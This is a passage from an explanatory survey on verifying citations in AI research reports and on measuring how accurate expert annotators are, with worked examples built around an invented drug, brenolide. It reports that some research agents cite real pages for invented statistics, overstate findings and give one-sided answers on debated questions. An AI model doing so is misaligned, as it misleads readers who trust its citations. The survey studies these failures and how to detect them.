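GPT-5.1 caught more bad references when it could search databases, but it also raised more false alarms because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. The best result came from bibtex-updater, a program that applies fixed rules and passes only uncertain references to a language model. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit and leave the program out of their ranking.

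A checker's false-alarm rate can also change without notice. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the real references in May 2026 and 15% of the same references in September. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were not in its training data. Shortly before using a checker, a project should therefore test it on known real references of the same age and field as those it will check.

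Tests on tidy data can also overstate a checker's accuracy. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on references from tidy bibliographic records, and it flagged none of the 3,586 real ones. On references from actual manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889, or 48%. GPTZero's tool wrongly flagged 47% of them, although Fortune reports that the company calls it more than 99% accurate. Shi and colleagues' own checker wrongly flagged 5% and caught 95% of the bad references. Because they designed both the test and the winning checker, an independent comparison might narrow the gap, but it is unlikely to remove it, since their checker was tested on the same messy references.

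Conferences that check references automatically have had to deal with false alarms on live submissions. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference that received 19,525 valid submissions, ran a program that looked up every reference in several databases and on the web. Its chairs report a "significant false positive rate", without giving a number, and mention cited papers whose titles the submitting authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged submission. The chairs rejected submissions with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal. In 2026, ACL, a language-technology conference, also had people confirm each flag before it rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted.

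An annotation project has less at stake than a conference that may be accusing an author of misconduct, but it also needs a program to narrow the list of citations and a person to decide whether the remaining works exist.

### What authors and reviewers check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. When asked directly, 86.7% said they verify references, yet 41.5% admitted to copying reference records without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited tool-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fabricated one. Of all respondents, 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for accuracy.

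The survey is small, and people who care about the problem were probably more likely to answer. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures may be worse. Journal review also seems to miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

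Disclosure rules do not reliably reveal when authors use AI for references. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues audited required authors to acknowledge any use of AI, but no paper's authors acknowledged using it for references. One paper's authors acknowledged using AI only to correct their grammar, yet the web address in a genuine reference ended in a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links.

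## Checking that a cited work supports the claim

Suppose the annotator finds Harding and Pruett's paper in the journal's archive. The reference is real, but the report may still misstate what the paper found. To check, the annotator has to find the relevant passage, understand it and compare it with the claim.

Finding the relevant passage in the cited work is a large part of checking a citation. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had students label 3,063 citations to 100 widely cited papers, then tested programs on the same task. When one program had to pick 20 sentences from the cited paper, it found only about half of the sentences that the students had marked as evidence, and it labelled 59% of citations correctly. When it was given the students' sentences instead, it labelled 73% correctly.

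### From the citation to a label

An annotator can work in this order:

1. Decide which words the citation covers, if nobody settled this when splitting the text into claims.
2. Find the passage in the full text, including tables and supplementary files, and copy it into the record.
3. Compare the patients, the treatment, the outcome and the numbers with those in the claim.
4. Compare the strength of the conclusion, such as "prevents" in the report with "is associated with" in the paper.
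5. Check whether the passage reports the paper's own result or cites another work for it.
6. If the claim has several citations, read them all and judge what they support together.

Take the claim that brenolide patients with type 2 diabetes had a 31% lower rate of admission for heart failure.

| Label | What the annotator might find in the cited paper |
|---|---|
| Full support | the same rate, outcome and patients |
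| Partial support | the same rate and outcome, but no mention of diabetes |
| No support | a study of brenolide and kidney function |
| Contradiction | a rate that was 13% lower |
| Source inaccessible | a paywall |

These labels describe the citation, so the claim still needs its own label. When a citation had several faults, Sarol and colleagues asked annotators to label the most serious one, ranking contradiction first, but the annotators did not do this consistently.

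The guidelines also need a rule for rounding. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a citation that credits a dataset with 300 more annotations than an earlier dataset, when the real difference was 278. The paper's annotators marked this as an error, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference correctly and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation.

Annotators should probably group claims by the source they cite and check each group together. Han and colleagues found that an automatic checker's F1 score rose from 87.25 to 91.61 when it received 20 claims citing the same source at a time, and the cost per thousand claims fell from $12.84 to $3.46. The score dropped back to 87.25 when the checker saw only selected parts of the source. People may also judge better after reading more of the paper, and with grouped claims they would have to read it only once.

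### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources, taken together, fully support. Suppose a paragraph contains five claims that need a citation:

| Claim | Citations | What the annotator finds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | full support |
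| B | 2 | one gives full support, the other is about a different drug |
| C | 2 | each supports half of the claim |
| D | 1 | no support |
| E | 0 | nothing to check |

Four of the six citations help, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. The sources fully support claims A, B and C, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. If the annotator instead requires every citation to support the whole claim by itself, both citations for C fail, and precision drops to 33% and recall to 40%.

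A model can raise this kind of precision by citing less, just as it can raise the other kind by writing less. If the model kept only the citation for A, its precision would be 100% and its recall 20%.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues), an audit of AI search and research systems, calls precision "citation accuracy". It also measures citation thoroughness. This is calculated by counting every pair of a statement and a listed source that supports it, then finding the fraction of those pairs that the answer cites. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7. There are ten supporting pairs, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Low thoroughness is not necessarily a fault. If three sources support a statement, citing one is enough for a reader to check it, but the thoroughness for that statement is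 a third.

### How a real work gets misattributed

Some citations lead to the wrong paper. Liu, Zhou and colleagues collected misattributed references from published articles, including a study of moth mating cited for a claim about organic materials in electronics. A fault in the system that resolves DOIs had caused thousands of unrelated studies to cite the moth paper.

An overstated citation is harder to notice than a citation to the wrong paper. One article justified its use of three focus groups by citing studies that it said recommended this number, but the cited review had only counted how many groups other researchers used. The same researchers who wrote the review later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had turned a description of this kind into a recommendation. Models also overstate findings. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*,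 versions of GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a lymphoma guideline, and both tended to call modest treatment effects "practice-changing".

A dropped qualifier can have the same effect. In an example from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, a citing sentence extends a finding about sentiment analysis on Twitter to all social media. In the brenolide report, leaving out "with type 2 diabetes" would extend the result to patients whom Harding and Pruett never studied.

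Authors also cite reviews for results from other studies. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, note that many researchers count this as an error. The reader does not find the original result in the cited work, and the review may have misreported it. Sarol and colleagues treated indirect citation as a minor error and grouped it with accurate citation when training their programs, because the content is often right. An annotator can similarly mark the claim as supported, flag the citation as indirect and follow it to the original study.

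Sometimes a claim needs several sources and the author cites only one. An article in Sarol and colleagues' collection links high body-mass index to heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer, but the paper it cites did not examine cancer. The annotator should label this partial support. If a second reference supported the link to cancer, an annotator who had judged each reference alone would need to combine the two judgments.

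### How often published papers misquote their sources

Medical researchers have measured these errors in journal articles since the 1980s, which gives a human baseline. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations, their term for places where an article cites a source for a claim. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% had major errors. One major error was a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose cited sources never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

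Their earlier review, Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total at 25.4%, with 11.9% major. The newer figure is lower because the rate is calculated differently. Many older studies divided errors by references, although articles cite the average reference about 1.6 times. An article with 100 references, 156 quotations and 25 errors has an error rate of 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 older studies, they got 17.0%, and they found no trend over time that would suggest authors have become more careful. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* made a similar correction and got 14.5%.

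Sarol and colleagues found faults in 39% of citations, partly because they defined faults more broadly. They counted citations whose purpose was unclear, often because the author had cited several works at once, and these alone made up 13.6%. Without them and the indirect citations, the rate is about 23%. Their sample also does not represent medicine as a whole, because it consisted of widely cited papers and articles that cited them repeatedly.

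### How well research systems' citations hold up

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public search and deep research systems 303 questions, of which 168 were about debated issues and the rest came from experts in various fields. GPT-5 judged whether each page supported each statement. The paper's summary gives citation accuracy for deep research as 40% to 80%, but its full results range from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode. For Gemini's deep research mode, the text gives 40.3% and the table 50.3%.

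There are other reasons to treat the individual scores with caution. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). Perplexity's research mode had a citation accuracy of 58%, yet its sources reportedly supported only 2.5% of its relevant statements. Its answers averaged about six citations, so it is possible but unlikely that both figures are right, because nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant.

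In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. An annotator who opens a link and finds a page on the right subject therefore has little evidence that the page supports the claim.

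More searching seemed to make the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages were still on topic. All these scores may be too low, because the method treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant to cover only some of them.

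*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) measured citation recall for three open-source systems and traced the errors. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were statements that the system's source material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a statement's source. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements, and the system often cited a real page for an invented statistic. Two reports with equally low recall can therefore need different repairs, such as restoring missing citations or removing unsupported claims.

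| Study | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | citation precision | 31% (GPT-5 web search) | 79% (GPT-5 deep research) |
| Onweller and colleagues, commercial models | claims that the cited page supports | 39% (GPT-5 Mini) | 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Hirsch and colleagues | citation recall | 7% (TrajectoryKit) | 59% (AI-Q) |
| DeepResearch Bench, as reported by Rao and colleagues | citation accuracy | 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) | 94% (Claude with search) |

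In a larger test of AI-Q on 50 tasks, precision was 87.6% and recall was 64.5%. Most of its citations were good, but about a third of the sentences that needed support were not supported by their citations. Instructing AI-Q not to use information without a citation raised precision to 91.0% and recall to 69.6%.

Han and colleagues scored reports on 50 expert-level tasks for information integrity, including citation support and the accuracy of claims. Deep research systems scored between 6.0 and 7.1 out of 10, and models without web search between 1.1 and 2.3. Because these scores combine several measures, they cannot be converted into a share of correct citations. In SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers described in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee full support, even when the model had retrieved documents.

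Whether models cite more accurately than people depends on the study. About 83% of quotations in the medical articles are free of errors, so a model with 94% precision would do better than people and one with 79% would do worse. These figures are hard to compare, though, because people judged the medical articles, which had been published in journals, while models judged most of the web reports. None of these tests includes the newest models, which may do better.

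The scores also treat missing pages differently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of pages that they could not open. Rao and colleagues warn that support scores are too high if they ignore invented addresses. If 10% of a report's addresses are invented and 80% of the remaining pages support the claims that cite them, precision is 72% when invented addresses count as failures and 80% when they are ignored.

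### What a perfect citation score leaves open

A report can quote every source correctly and still be wrong if the sources are wrong. Sarol and colleagues point out that researchers continue to cite retracted papers. A sentence that exactly matches a retracted paper would count as fully supported. Sources also go out of date, as the SciFact abstract on ADHD medication may have. An annotator can check for a retraction notice in a minute, but needs a new search to find out whether later studies have superseded a paper.

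A model can also select only sources that support one side. GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest citation accuracy in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, yet 54.7% of its answers to debate questions gave only one side. It even gave opposite one-sided answers when asked about the same debate from opposite sides, and both answers could have perfect citations. In a report on brenolide, a model could accurately cite three favourable trials and omit two unfavourable ones.

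Uncited claims never enter the calculation of precision. They were also missing from the human baseline, since Baethge and Jergas found no study that had measured how often authors omit a necessary citation. Tracing uncited claims to earlier references, as Han and colleagues do, brings some of them back in. If C(s) is the set of works that sentence s cites, and R(s) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the checker uses

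V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(k), for every sentence k in R(s)

The sentence "The benefit appeared within three months" has no citation, but it depends on the sentence that cites Harding and Pruett, so the annotator should look for the three-month result in their paper. If a claim has no citation and doesn't depend on a sentence that has one, the annotator needs to search for evidence independently.

### Can a non-expert judge support reliably?

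One reply to these objections is that non-experts can reliably judge only whether a cited work supports a claim. An annotator who cannot assess a heart drug can still compare a claim about it with the cited text. On this view, a project without specialists should check and report only whether the work supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

Studies of agreement between annotators allow a partial test. They use Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

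| Study | Annotators | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarol and colleagues | life-science students | full paper | 0.18, rising to 0.31 |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | two language-technology researchers | passage supplied | 0.63 and 0.76 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | graduate students | the system's input supplied | 0.71 |
| Baethge and Jergas, seven studies | raters of medical articles | cited works | 0.73 on average |

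Agreement was poor when students had to find the evidence in a full paper, even though they had experience reading such papers. It was much better in the two studies that supplied the material. Other differences also contributed. Sarol and colleagues' students chose among eight labels, several of which overlap. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' annotators had helped write the definitions and had deliberately introduced most of the errors they judged. The medical raters agreed well on average, but in one study cited by Jergas and Baethge, kappa for minor errors was only 0.26.

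Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Two people who know nothing about removing alcohol from wine could both accept Gemini's citation of a study of the wrong machine, an error Wu and colleagues found in its report.

Automatic checkers are also good at judging whether a citation is correct but poor at identifying specific kinds of error. With reasoning switched on, the eight models that Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested scored 92 to 97 out of 100 at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but only 28 to 53 at recognising overgeneralised findings.

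The reply therefore holds for names, numbers and direct statements, if someone has found the right passage. It is much weaker for the scope and strength of a conclusion, where a small change in wording can matter to a patient. The work is also slow. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes per sentence, so 300 sentences would take one person about 50 hours. A project with few specialists could have them find the passages and judge words such as "prevents", while others compare names and numbers.

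## Measuring how often expert annotators are right

Agreement between annotators only sets an upper limit on their accuracy, though researchers often report it as evidence that the labels are accurate. When two people disagree about whether a claim is supported, one of them is wrong. Two annotators who agree on 80% of claims can therefore be right at most 90% of the time on average, and their accuracy could be far lower.

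Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are false, and two cardiologists rely on the same outdated review. Both catch the same 16 false claims and accept the other 14. They agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but each has mislabeled 14 claims.

In their pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators often deferred to the first when the report was slightly outside their field. This raises agreement without making the labels more accurate. On a narrow subject there may be only one qualified person, who can at best repeat the work later. When the *DeepFact* experts relabelled claims about a month after the main study, with verdicts from AI models on the screen, 92.7% of their labels stayed the same. But repeated labels can be consistently wrong, because an expert who has never heard of a contradictory trial will probably overlook it both times.

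To measure accuracy directly, a project can hide known-answer claims, whose correct labels it already has, among the claims that annotators are checking.

### How to make a known-answer claim

The easiest kind to make is a planted error, a true sentence changed to make it false. The person changing it only has to confirm that the change introduced an error, which is much quicker than checking a new claim against the literature. To keep the errors realistic, Huang and colleagues worked from a list of 22 kinds of mistake, grouped by stage of research and based on mistakes that models had made in the pilot.

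| Stage | Kinds of mistake | Example of a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | invented source, wrong paper cited, outdated source | two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil swap places, so each gets credit for the other's finding |
| Analysing it | distorted number, correlation treated as cause, separate studies merged | "one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" becomes one in every 300 (an ARG is an antibiotic resistance gene) |
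| Generalising from it | dropped qualifier, one small study treated as general truth | a learner's persistence, one of several factors in listening scores, becomes the "primary factor" |

For the brenolide sentence, a project that had confirmed the original could change 31% to 13% or drop "with type 2 diabetes".

Supported claims take more work because every part of the sentence has to be right. Huang and colleagues chose sentences that had a citation and made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic, and avoided broad claims, such as that a method is the best available. A language model first checked that the cited source supported the sentence. A person then confirmed this and checked that the claim was narrow enough.

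It is harder to test whether annotators use "inconclusive" correctly, because the people running the project would have to know that no evidence exists. The closest they can come is to give annotators a finding credited to a study they made up.

After the main study, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the known-answer claims and explained how they had made them. The experts agreed with all but one of the answers (99.3%). That makes serious faults in the answers unlikely, although agreeing with an answer they are shown is easier than finding it themselves.

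### The DeepFact study

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. They chose students because more senior researchers in the pilot had often paid less attention to fine details. Each student needed a first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area they would check.

Each student wrote six research questions. Three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, each answered two of them, and the student picked the report from each system that they felt more confident checking. At three reports per person, the study's test set of 15 implies about five experts.

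The experts labelled about 40 claims in each report, roughly a quarter of which had known answers. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew they had to pass a hidden test to be paid in full. They also recorded their confidence in each verdict.

The final test set contains 621 claims, of which 143 have known answers (120 planted errors and 23 supported claims). Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% in later rounds, when they could see verdicts and evidence from AI models.

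### What the 60.8% means

With 143 claims, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.608 × 0.392 / 143) = 0.08

so the experts' accuracy was probably between 53% and 69%. This calculation treats the 143 answers as independent, but about five people gave them, and a careless or unlucky person makes many mistakes. If answers from the same expert have a correlation of just 0.05, the margin grows to about 12 points.

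Of the 143 known-answer claims, 120 were false, so an annotator who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading it would have scored 84%. The experts scored lower because they tried to tell true claims from false ones and accepted many of the false ones. They made 56 mistakes. Only 23 claims were supported, so the experts must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors, and they missed 56 if they accepted every supported claim.

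Huang and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds of claim separately. The next table shows three ways to reach 87 correct labels. The last column estimates the same experts' accuracy on the study's ordinary claims, 27% of which were unsupported, assuming they did equally well on each kind.

| Supported claims accepted | Planted errors caught | Accuracy on ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
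| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 (53%) | 87% |
| 20 of 23 | 67 of 120 (56%) | 79% |
| 15 of 23 | 72 of 120 (60%) | 64% |

We therefore can't conclude that experts are wrong about two in five claims in a typical report. But even the first row is worrying, because the experts would still accept nearly half of the false claims, and about 15% of their "supported" labels would be wrong.

Planted errors may also be harder or easier to catch than real ones. In the example about bacterial cells, the altered sentence lost the link to its source, so an annotator had to find the source first. But models make similar mistakes unprompted. One report in the study said that positive emotions went with higher engagement among language learners and negative emotions with lower participation, but the research it described had not separated positive from negative emotions.

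The experts also had limited time. The first round took about two thirds of the expert time on the test set. If that share holds for all 400 hours of the project, the experts spent about 17 minutes per claim in that round, too little for the hardest ones. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* says that the experts did not lack expertise and that the task was unusually demanding. The pilot gives this some support, since annotators' attention faded over long sessions. But the study had no comparison group with more time or less expertise, so it cannot separate these causes.

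It also can't show how well a team would do, because each claim generally had one annotator. If two experts each caught 55% of planted errors and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 80%. Two specialists trained on the same literature would probably catch fewer.

The result shows that specialists can accept a large share of subtle errors in their own field, even when their pay depends on catching them. A project that uses one expert per claim should measure the labels' accuracy before treating them as correct.

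### What exam questions add

Two sets of very hard exam questions provide further evidence about experts, though answering a question is a different task from checking a claim.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that its makers call "Google-proof" because the answers are hard to find by searching the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD-level experts answered 65% correctly, and skilled non-experts with web access answered 34%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and searching evidently did little to replace training in the subject. Non-experts would probably do better at comparing a claim with a passage that someone has already found, since they would not have to solve a problem.

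When an expert's answer differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the key on 96.3% of the 198 questions in the "diamond" set, the hardest part of GPQA. Few of the key's answers can be wrong unless the model saw them in training or makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

A research group at NYU concedes in a post that some diamond questions probably contain mistakes. The post discusses false positives, in which an expert validator seems to confirm a faulty question. The writer guesses that these are rare but has not measured them, and can think of only one way to do so. The question writers and validators would have to discuss every question to see whether they understood it in the same way, because matching answers alone would not reveal the problem.

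Errors are much more common in the other set, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Experts from many fields wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models had failed to answer. This rule favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models solve 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, the rule keeps the 50 with a wrong key and 190 with a correct one, so about 21% of the remaining keys are wrong.

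Reviewers could have caught these mistakes, but they did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Several groups later checked the answers more carefully.

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science | biology and chemistry | about 29% wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | experts disputed about 18% |
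| Phan and colleagues | all subjects | experts disputed 15.4% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16 answers wrong or physically impossible |
| Zhai and colleagues | all 2,500 | 668 verified as released, 1,143 revised, 689 left uncertain |

*Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, published by The Decoder, reports that FutureHouse combined human review with an AI analysis of the published literature. Phan and colleagues replied that a question needs several reviewers, because one dissenting expert may be mistaken. On their own biology, chemistry and health questions, the disputed share rises from 18% to 25% if a single objection is enough to count an answer as disputed. This accounts for much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep correcting.

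Their point about single reviewers is fair, and the *DeepFact* result supports it. But on a narrow question, the one reviewer who disagrees may be the only one who knows the subject, and a majority rule would then keep the wrong answer. The true error rate in biology and chemistry could be near either figure.

Some disputed answers reflect different conventions rather than mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a question on metal fatigue whose answer key assumes a limit of 10⁷ load cycles, although 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. An annotator labelling a claim about such a limit could disagree with the gold label and be equally correct.

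*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The 1,143 revisions include fixes to missing assumptions and faulty notation, so 46% is not the share of wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. The models' attempts helped to flag and repair questions, so the corrections may favour answers that models give. Even so, the audits leave little doubt that the original answer key had enough errors to distort comparisons between models.

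The same selection problem can affect known-answer claims. A project that discards claims its annotators find easy and keeps those they appear to get wrong will collect claims whose recorded answers are faulty. It should confirm the answers first, then choose claims without considering how anyone performed on them.

### How many to plant, and what to report

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb for projects that judge workers only by known-answer questions. Under this rule, the number of known-answer questions each worker gets is about the square root of the number of labels they give, so an expert who labels 124 claims would get 11. The *DeepFact* experts got about 29 each.

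Eleven claims may be enough to expose someone who is guessing, but they are far too few for reporting accuracy. The following margins apply to annotators who are right about 80% of the time, with independent answers:

| Known-answer claims | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

A hundred claims, pooled across annotators, is a reasonable minimum for a project that will publish its labels. At 17 minutes each and $30 an hour, they would cost about $850 in expert time.

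Half of the test claims should be planted errors and half should be supported claims, because annotators can accept errors or reject supported claims. With only 23 supported claims, an acceptance rate of 87% has a margin of error of about 14 points. An even mix also reduces the risk that annotators notice many false claims and become more suspicious than in ordinary work. The planted errors in *DeepFact* raised the share of unsupported claims from 27% to about 41%, while an even mix of the same size would have raised it to about 33%.

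The supported half should include some broad claims if specialists can confirm them, since narrow statistics are the easiest to verify. Real, confirmed errors from a project's earlier reports are a useful addition to the planted ones.

Annotators must not be able to recognise the known-answer claims. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) recommends placing them at random. Reusing a small pool of them is risky, since workers notice the repeats. The survey also describes payment schemes that reward correct answers and reduce pay for each claim skipped. A factuality project should be careful about penalising skips, because an annotator who loses money by choosing "inconclusive" has a reason to guess.

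The published results should report separately how often annotators catch planted errors and how often they accept supported claims, with counts and the number of annotators. Suppose five cardiologists label 500 ordinary claims and 100 claims with known answers. They catch 33 of 50 planted errors (66%, 95% confidence interval 52% to 78%) and accept 46 of 50 supported claims (92%, 95% confidence interval 81% to 97%). They also mark 120 of the ordinary claims (24%) as unsupported.

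These rates make it possible to correct the 24%. If c is the share of unsupported claims that annotators catch, a the share of supported claims they accept, and u the share they label unsupported, then

true unsupported share = (u − (1 − a)) / (c + a − 1)

For the cardiologists, this gives (0.24 − 0.08) / 0.58, or about 28%. The corrected figure assumes that they judge ordinary claims as accurately as known-answer ones, and it is subject to the uncertainty in both rates, so it is best reported alongside the raw 24%. It also doesn't identify which of the 380 claims they accepted are wrong.

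## Using a model to help the annotator judge

A model can search far more papers than an annotator has time to read, and the experts in *DeepFact* did much better once they could see AI models' verdicts and evidence. But a model can also persuade an expert to accept a wrong answer. How often it corrects or misleads annotators depends largely on what they see and in what order.

### Four kinds of help

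Suppose an annotator who has never studied cardiology has to judge whether brenolide, the invented drug, prevents heart failure.

| Help | What the annotator might see | What it lets them do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | three paragraphs from Harding and Pruett's paper | compare the claim with the text without having to find the right page | the deciding paragraph is missing |
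| Verdict with rationale | "Inconclusive: doctors may have given the drug to healthier patients" | check an argument instead of constructing one | the verdict is wrong but the rationale reads well |
| Critique | "The paper reports an association, and the report turns it into prevention" | notice a fault they did not know to look for | the model invented the fault |
| Debate | one model defends the claim and another attacks it | choose between arguments that an opponent has tried to refute | the more persuasive side is wrong |

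A critique only points out faults and leaves the decision to the annotator. The evidence on critiques is limited. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than the model alone.

### How the DeepFact experts changed their answers

Huang and colleagues recorded each expert's label before and after the expert saw an AI agent's verdict and rationale. The table covers the 143 claims whose answers were known, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

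| Expert alone | Agent | Expert afterwards | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 22.4% | 32 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| right | right | right | 44.8% | 64 |
| right | wrong | right | 13.3% | 19 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

The experts corrected 32 wrong labels and changed 4 correct ones to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 60.8% to 80.4%. The agent was right on 104 claims, or 73%, so the experts did better than if they had copied its answers.

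When the expert was wrong and the agent right, the expert switched to the right answer on 32 of 40 claims (80%). When the expert was right and the agent wrong, the expert switched to the agent's wrong answer on 4 of 23 (17%). With only 23 claims, the true value of the second rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 37%.

These rates help to show when a model's help is worth having. Let h be the share of claims that annotators get right alone and g the share that the model gets right. Let c be the share of their mistakes that annotators correct when the model is right, and s the share of right answers they give up when it is wrong. If the mistakes of the two are independent, the help corrects more labels than it spoils when

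(1 − h) × g × c > h × (1 − g) × s

With the *DeepFact* values for h, c and s, the model only has to be right about 25% of the time. If annotators were already right on 90% of claims, the model would have to be right about two thirds of the time. Skilled annotators therefore need a more accurate model than less skilled annotators do.

Of the 28 claims the experts still got wrong, 16 were ones the agent had also got wrong, rather than cases where an expert deferred to the agent. When an expert and the agent made the same mistake, the expert never corrected it.

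Part of the improvement may have come from added suspicion or a second look rather than good advice. Most of the known-answer claims were false, so any helper that made the experts more suspicious would have raised their scores. No comparison group took a second look without help. The totals match the first round of help, which used the weakest of the three agents the experts saw, so the later agents may have corrected or misled them at different rates.

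### Agreement with and without the model's reasoning

ContraCrow takes claims from biology papers and searches the literature for findings that contradict them. For example, it flagged a 2010 finding that the protein LEF1 is associated with longer survival in colorectal cancer, because a study published a year later found the opposite. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) asked experts to check ContraCrow's findings in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*. The researchers worried that the experts would lean towards agreeing with ContraCrow's reasoning, so they added a second task that left it out.

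| | Reasoning shown | Reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100, all flagged as contradicted | 30, of which 20 were flagged |
| Evidence | up to 10 passages that ContraCrow cited | up to 15 passages that it considered |
| Experts per claim | one | at least two |
| Agreement with ContraCrow | 70% | 60.4% |
| Agreement between experts | not measured | 75.5% |

The 70% is the share of flagged contradictions that experts confirmed, while the 60% also includes claims on which the experts and ContraCrow agreed that there was no contradiction. The drop from 70% to 60% therefore does not measure the effect of seeing the reasoning.

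The effect on flagged claims may have been larger than ten points. ContraCrow had flagged 20 of the 30 claims, and 60% agreement means the experts agreed with it on about 18 of the 30. If they agreed on 9 of the 10 unflagged claims, they confirmed only 9 of the 20 flagged ones, or 45%. To confirm 70% of the flagged claims, they would have had to disagree with ContraCrow on 6 of the 10 unflagged ones, which seems unlikely.

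Some of that effect was probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the reasoning also pointed experts to the relevant sentences, which are easy to miss among 15 long passages. A third group that saw the cited passages without the reasoning would have helped separate the two effects. Neither task had known answers, so the results measure agreement and cannot show which group was more accurate. The experts agreed with each other more than with ContraCrow, which suggests that the system flags too many contradictions, and Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that it is overconfident. When experts saw its reasoning, they confirmed 70% of the contradictions it rated moderate and the same share of those it rated strong.

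### Evidence without a verdict

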